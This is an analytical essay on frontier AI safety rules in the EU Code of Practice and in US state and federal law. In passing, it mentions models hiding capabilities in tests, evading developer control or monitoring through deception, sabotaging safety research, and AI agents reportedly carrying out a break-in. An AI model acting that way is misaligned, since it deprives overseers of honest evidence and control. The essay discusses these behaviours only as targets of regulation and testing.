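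Next the company identifies the risks. The Code takes part of this decision away from the company by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company decides which other risks to add, but it must consider a longer list of examples, including threats to privacy, infrastructure and democratic processes, along with any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. During the drafting, people disagreed about whether more of these risks should be compulsory. Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had helped to negotiate the Act, urged the Commission to reject any Code that did not protect fundamental rights and democracy as well as health and safety. The final Code covers part of that concern under manipulation and leaves much of the rest to the company's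 judgement.

For each risk, the company works out how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company chooses the tests, but they must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended exploration. Testers must try to elicit dangerous behaviour as hard as a real attacker would, and use techniques that reduce the chance of the model hiding its capabilities. They also need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, since testing a model that refuses to discuss pathogens reveals little about its capabilities in that area. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. On that schedule, testing for a 1 October release would have to begin by early September, or earlier if the company wants time to fix what it finds.

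### When a company may skip outside evaluation

Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. They must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and they need relevant expertise and good information security. The company selects them and explains its choice to the AI Office. The evaluators cannot veto the release, and the company only has to report whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

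The company may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose the October model is a cheaper version of one the company released in spring. The company can use the exemption for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the spring model on relevant benchmarks.
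- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company makes this judgement and justifies it in its report to the AI Office. The exemption is sensible for minor variants, and a model that is much more capable should fail the benchmark condition.

There are two weaknesses, however. First, a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. A model that skips outside evaluation but completes the rest of the process can, it seems, become the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up over several releases to a large one that no outsider has tested. The AI Office could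 object that this defeats the Code's purpose, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

The other exemption applies when the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, it can go ahead with its own tests but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exemption could matter more in practice, because qualified evaluators are scarce. A company also has little commercial reason to search hard for someone who might delay its release. The AI Office sees the company's explanation, but by then the model may already be on sale.

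### Who sets the acceptable level of risk?

The company now compares the test results with the risk levels in its framework. It sets these levels itself, but the Code requires them to be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain how the levels keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

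The Code lets each company set its own risk limits if it can justify them, so two companies could both follow the Code and make different decisions about the same test result. Suppose tests show that novices using a model can complete 30% of the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. A company with a limit of 25% must add safeguards or hold the model back. A company with a limit of 50% and a safety margin of 10 percentage points would act only at 40%, so it may release the model. The Code sets no maximum for expected deaths or for the probability of a catastrophe, and it even allows a company to express its estimate of a risk in words, such as "moderate".

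One argument for this flexibility is that methods for measuring these risks are still changing, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge, and a number chosen in 2025 might soon be obsolete. But the company that chooses the limit also earns the revenue from the release. Setting the limit in advance helps a little, because it is harder for the company to call a result acceptable after promising to treat it as unacceptable. The company can still revise its framework before release, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

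Once the company has set its limit, the Code commits it to more than Article 55 explicitly requires. The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development and use as well as release, a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

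The company chooses the safeguards too. It might filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to users it has vetted. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. The Code comes closer to setting a minimum for cybersecurity. The company must protect the model against insiders and against a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for any stronger attackers it expects. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

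### What the AI Office sees, and when

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by 1 October. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, how it tested the model and what it found. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples let officials see some of the evidence behind a reassuring score, although the company does the sampling itself.

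The timing of the report limits what the AI Office can do with it. The company may submit it on the day it releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, but it must first send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The Office might therefore receive the detailed test results about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

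The public sees much less. The company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Outside researchers often won't be able to tell from these summaries whether a company's limit was reasonable.

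After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives some independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company sets the criteria for admitting evaluators, but it must publish them and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. A critical finding can therefore become public without the company's agreement, which makes this one of the Code's better protections against self-serving judgements. A model that is similarly safe to an earlier one is again exempt.

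If the October model remains among the company's most capable, the company must usually update its Model Report by 1 April. It must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a near miss (an event that could have become a serious incident).

A company must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies and 15 if it seriously harms health, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then investigates the cause itself, updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office therefore learns of an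 incident quickly if the company notices it, but the explanation of what went wrong comes mostly from the company.

### Do common benchmarks test for the right dangers?

The quality of a company's tests limits how well it can decide what is safe enough. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers report scores, cover the dangers in the Code. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and selected five benchmarks that these companies commonly use. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions across the six benchmarks.

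Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, recording which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code each one tested. The researchers then tried three AI models as labellers and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, to label the full set. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

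The benchmarks mostly tested whether models make mistakes. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination, or presenting false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance (a question could count towards both). No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The table shows the study's counts for the four compulsory risks. The last column includes only questions about the most directly dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers or, for loss of control, acting autonomously.

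| Risk | All related questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 16 |

Even the middle column overstates the coverage. Most of the 844 questions on loss of control are labelled "misalignment", but Prandi and colleagues found that these mainly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being switched off.

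Prandi and colleagues conclude only that common benchmarks are not enough on their own to show that a company has assessed the risks. Their study does not show that companies leave these dangers untested, because it covered only six general benchmarks. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used specialised biology tests from SecureBio. Companies also run adversarial tests and studies of how much a model helps novices, both of which the Code lists as suitable methods.

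Specialised benchmarks fill some of the gaps. RE-Bench, from the American evaluation group METR, tests AI research skills, and RepliBench, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests abilities a model would need to copy itself. Both came out before the study, so part of the gap comes from the researchers' choice of benchmarks. There does not seem to be a newer count that includes such tests, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remains.

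### Can the AI Office reject a company's answer?

In November 2026, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on test results and how much compute a company used.

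Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that giving companies so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. They note that an agent's risks depend partly on the tools and setting that other firms give it, which the model's developer cannot fully anticipate. A developer could therefore make an honest declaration before release that later turns out to be wrong. The Code partly addresses this by requiring tests with the kinds of tools the company expects people to use. The paper and the letter are not entirely independent, since two of the paper's three authors work at The Future Society.

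The EU replies that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face fines or even bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. The AI Office does not have to accept what a company tells it, and can demand more evidence, test the model itself and ultimately have it withdrawn. Signatories must keep detailed records of their models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years, so a false statement in October could still be discovered much later.

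The Commission has begun to use these powers. In late August 2026 it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessments, and also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests show the Commission is willing to question companies' accounts, though the companies still supply the answers.

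Independent checking requires qualified people. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the AI Office has hired outside researchers for its oversight work, including specialists from METR. OpenAI researchers had also called in METR to investigate a break-in by the company's AI agents in July, which suggests that few people are qualified to do this work. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

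Even a well-staffed AI Office would find it harder to reject a company's limit on acceptable risk than to expose a false test result. It has no official limit to compare with the company's, so it would have to argue that the company's choice is not "appropriate" or falls short of the state of the art. The Code defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept among themselves, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. The AI Office can cite rivals' limits against a company that tolerates far more risk than they do, but it will have to rely on outside research if all the companies tolerate too much.

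## What do the US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws sets a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to doing that, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The bill California rejected

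SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that replaced it. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, and outside auditors would have checked its work. SB 1047 would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee their development.

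The ban on unreasonable risk amounted to a duty of care. A court could have found a company at fault even if it had fully followed its own safety rules. The ban resembled the negligence rule that Shavell analysed and had the same weakness, because courts would have had little basis for deciding how much care is enough for a frontier model.

The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that had spent $300 million on computing power would have risked fines of up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one.

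Supporters thought the bill was modest. thezvi wrote that the required safeguards and policies mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Critics especially disliked the shutdown requirement, calling it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, but the requirement covered only models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it probably would not have applied to downloaded copies.

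The governor had different objections. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He did not dispute the danger, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

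The argument about how people use a model works better for a program that ranks job applicants than for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the weapons risk exists wherever the model is available. Despite his argument about size, Newsom signed a law exactly one year later that also relies on a compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

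Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said after the veto that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office. His next bill made such commitments enforceable but left the companies to write them.

### How SB 53 took shape

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The group also recommended whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. Wiener then amended SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to follow the report.

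In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an annual outside audit of whether each company had complied with its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had removed them. The committee's analysis that month lists this among many changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential instead of public. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. In both versions, an incident that caused over $1 billion of damage also counted.

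### The company writes the rules and must then follow them

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it applies to any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model but few customers would therefore be exempt from most of the law's duties.

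The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
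- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a gap, because damage from an attack on a power grid might not count if criminals closely directed the model. The EU's Code of Practice has no such condition for cyberattacks, and it also covers harmful manipulation.

SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A company breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, but SB 53 does not prescribe any standard for the practices the framework describes.

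Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards of any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network. If the company releases such a model without the test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A rival whose framework doesn't include this promise can legally release an equally capable model without outside testing.

SB 53 therefore lets a company decide what to promise, but the company no longer has the final say on whether it kept the promise. Because the state can enforce every specific commitment, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep promises few and vague. Companies that signed the EU's Code have to set measurable risk levels, but they need to give their full safety frameworks only to the AI Office, so they could apparently publish something vaguer in California.

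A company can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model the next day and announce the change four weeks later.

### What companies must disclose in California

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far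 as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A company might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so a report due at release would come too late to reveal some of the danger. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries.

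Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the July 2025 version covered any unauthorised access to them. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

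Employees may be able to tell the state what these documents leave out. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public, whether to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their superiors. If a company dismisses such an employee and a court finds that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, and an engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

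Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law gives people harmed by a model no new right to compensation, but the state can still sue under other laws. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over a break-in by its AI models relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

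### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was stricter than SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have done in California. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

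Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul had a point, since a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. But the final version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban instead of making it more specific.

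The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. It is stricter in some respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

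New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and large developers will pay for it. The office can make rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions. New York's office could therefore demand information about a new kind of danger without another law, although the act does not expressly give it power to limit how much risk a company may accept.

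Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the office does not approve the model.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, mostly follows California's law, with New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As he signed it, Governor J.B. Pritzker warned against letting a handful of companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. This is the externality argument for regulation, though most of SB 315 deals with disclosure and does not make companies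 pay those costs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor every year begin in 2028. The company chooses an auditor with experience in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

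The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and explains any material departures from them. The report must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and has some discretion over what to redact.

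These audits could expose a broken promise that California's Attorney General would never hear about. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass.

Companies may be able to satisfy parts of these laws by complying with equivalent federal rules. California and New York allow this for incident reports. Illinois allows it only if the federal rules also require independent audits. These provisions would matter much less if the federal government succeeded in its attempts to preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject.

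| Text | Scope | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Models above thresholds for compute and training cost | The law, by banning unreasonable risk | Outside auditors and a new state board | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The company | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
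| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | The company, though a state office can require more disclosure | The state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | The company | An outside auditor each year from 2028, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The first compliance dispute

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That level requires additional safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to divert high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI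 also delayed full access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, and created a programme for vetted security professionals.

These measures mainly guard against people who want to misuse the model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its capabilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

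OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

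Critics disputed both the interpretation and the evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

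OpenAI itself described the evidence on autonomy as uncertain, which makes it harder to defend the missing safeguards as cautious. But whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what its framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. OpenAI had written the disputed passage, interpreted it and run the tests used to decide whether the safeguards were necessary. Still, the law let an outside group allege that OpenAI had acted illegally, not just that it had broken a promise.

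OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by changing its framework before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He said a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

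The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or court case over the release seems to have become public since, so companies still do not know how much weight a court would give their own interpretation of a framework.

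## What has the US federal government done?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. Presidents have instead directed federal agencies through executive orders, which a later president can cancel. In 2026 the Trump administration also began to influence when companies could release some of their most capable models, although no statute requires companies to get its approval. Three bills from late 2026 would put federal oversight into law.

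### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave frontier developers their first federal duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the model's protection against theft and its results in adversarial tests. The order did not require the model to pass any test. Biden's administration also created the AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers.

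President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a president could probably close it. CAISI still works through voluntary agreements (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

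After the federal duties ended, the states wrote most of the new rules, and the AI industry's allies in Washington tried to stop them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Later that year, an attempt to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed.

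Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. The threat does not seem to have deterred the states much. New York completed its RAISE Act in March 2026, Illinois followed in July, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto.

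On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework called for protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of these goals concerns catastrophic risk.

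In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the federal government would regulate what the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. The sponsors later split the 269-page draft into smaller bills because up to eight committees would have had to consider it. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

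### How early access turned into something like licensing

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies, but began to reconsider in spring 2026 after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity risks. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

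Thirty days would give officials time to find a danger while the company could still fix it, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice the AI Office may receive the full test results about three weeks after release. But the order left the company free to release the model regardless of what officials found.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic halted access on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

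Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. They can also apply within the United States, because US rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there as an export. A provider of an online model that can't check every user's nationality may find it easiest to shut the model down for everyone. Five Democratic senators later asked whether the administration planned to restrict foreign nationals' access to models inside the United States in this way (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

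OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next advanced model, GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI instead first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

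Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in October, and the Center for American Progress also sees government approval as an established practice. No law required OpenAI to wait, but by July every developer had seen the government take a rival's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Refusing a request would have been very risky, so the company could no longer count on making the final decision about release.

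An ordinary licensing law tells companies what they must prove, which agency decides, how long it can take and how to appeal. Members of Congress had trouble finding out any of this. House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used in its June decision, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards" (Warner's office, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

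Secrecy weakens the system as an incentive. A company would probably run extra tests if it knew they would win approval, because a blocked model earns nothing. If it doesn't know what officials want, it might do better to spend the money on lobbying them. Officials could also favour one company over another, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

Still, the administration took two frontier models off the market within days of starting its new policy. European regulators have the legal power to do the same but have been more cautious, and the European Commission began enforcement by sending companies questions. However, two known cases are little evidence that the US system is permanent, and this president or another could drop it without asking Congress.

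### What the companies promised in the Accord

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

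Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, while "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

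The Accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and does not rule out later regulation, AP reports. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

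The promise of an outside auditor goes beyond what California or New York requires, and it comes a year before Illinois's audit requirement starts. It also covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. How much the audits reveal will depend on what evidence the auditors see and who reads their reports. An auditor who checks only that a safety team exists would learn little about whether its tests are any good.

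AP describes no penalty for a company that breaks the Accord, though the government might still have ways to respond. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could face a case for deceiving consumers, and the administration could make the company's next release more difficult, as it did with Anthropic in June. Neither threat would work well against a company that openly admitted it was late, because a consumer protection case requires deception and pressure over the next release would depend on what the president wanted at the time.

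### Is voluntary action enough?

Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". AP reports that he regards AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the American stock market. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes another September post, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is consistent with the administration's approach in June, when it kept the discretion to stop a model without binding itself to any rules.

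His allies in Congress make a more conventional argument. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, said that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete and could leave the country behind China. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few concern catastrophic risk, so the estimate is a poor guide to what frontier safety laws cost.

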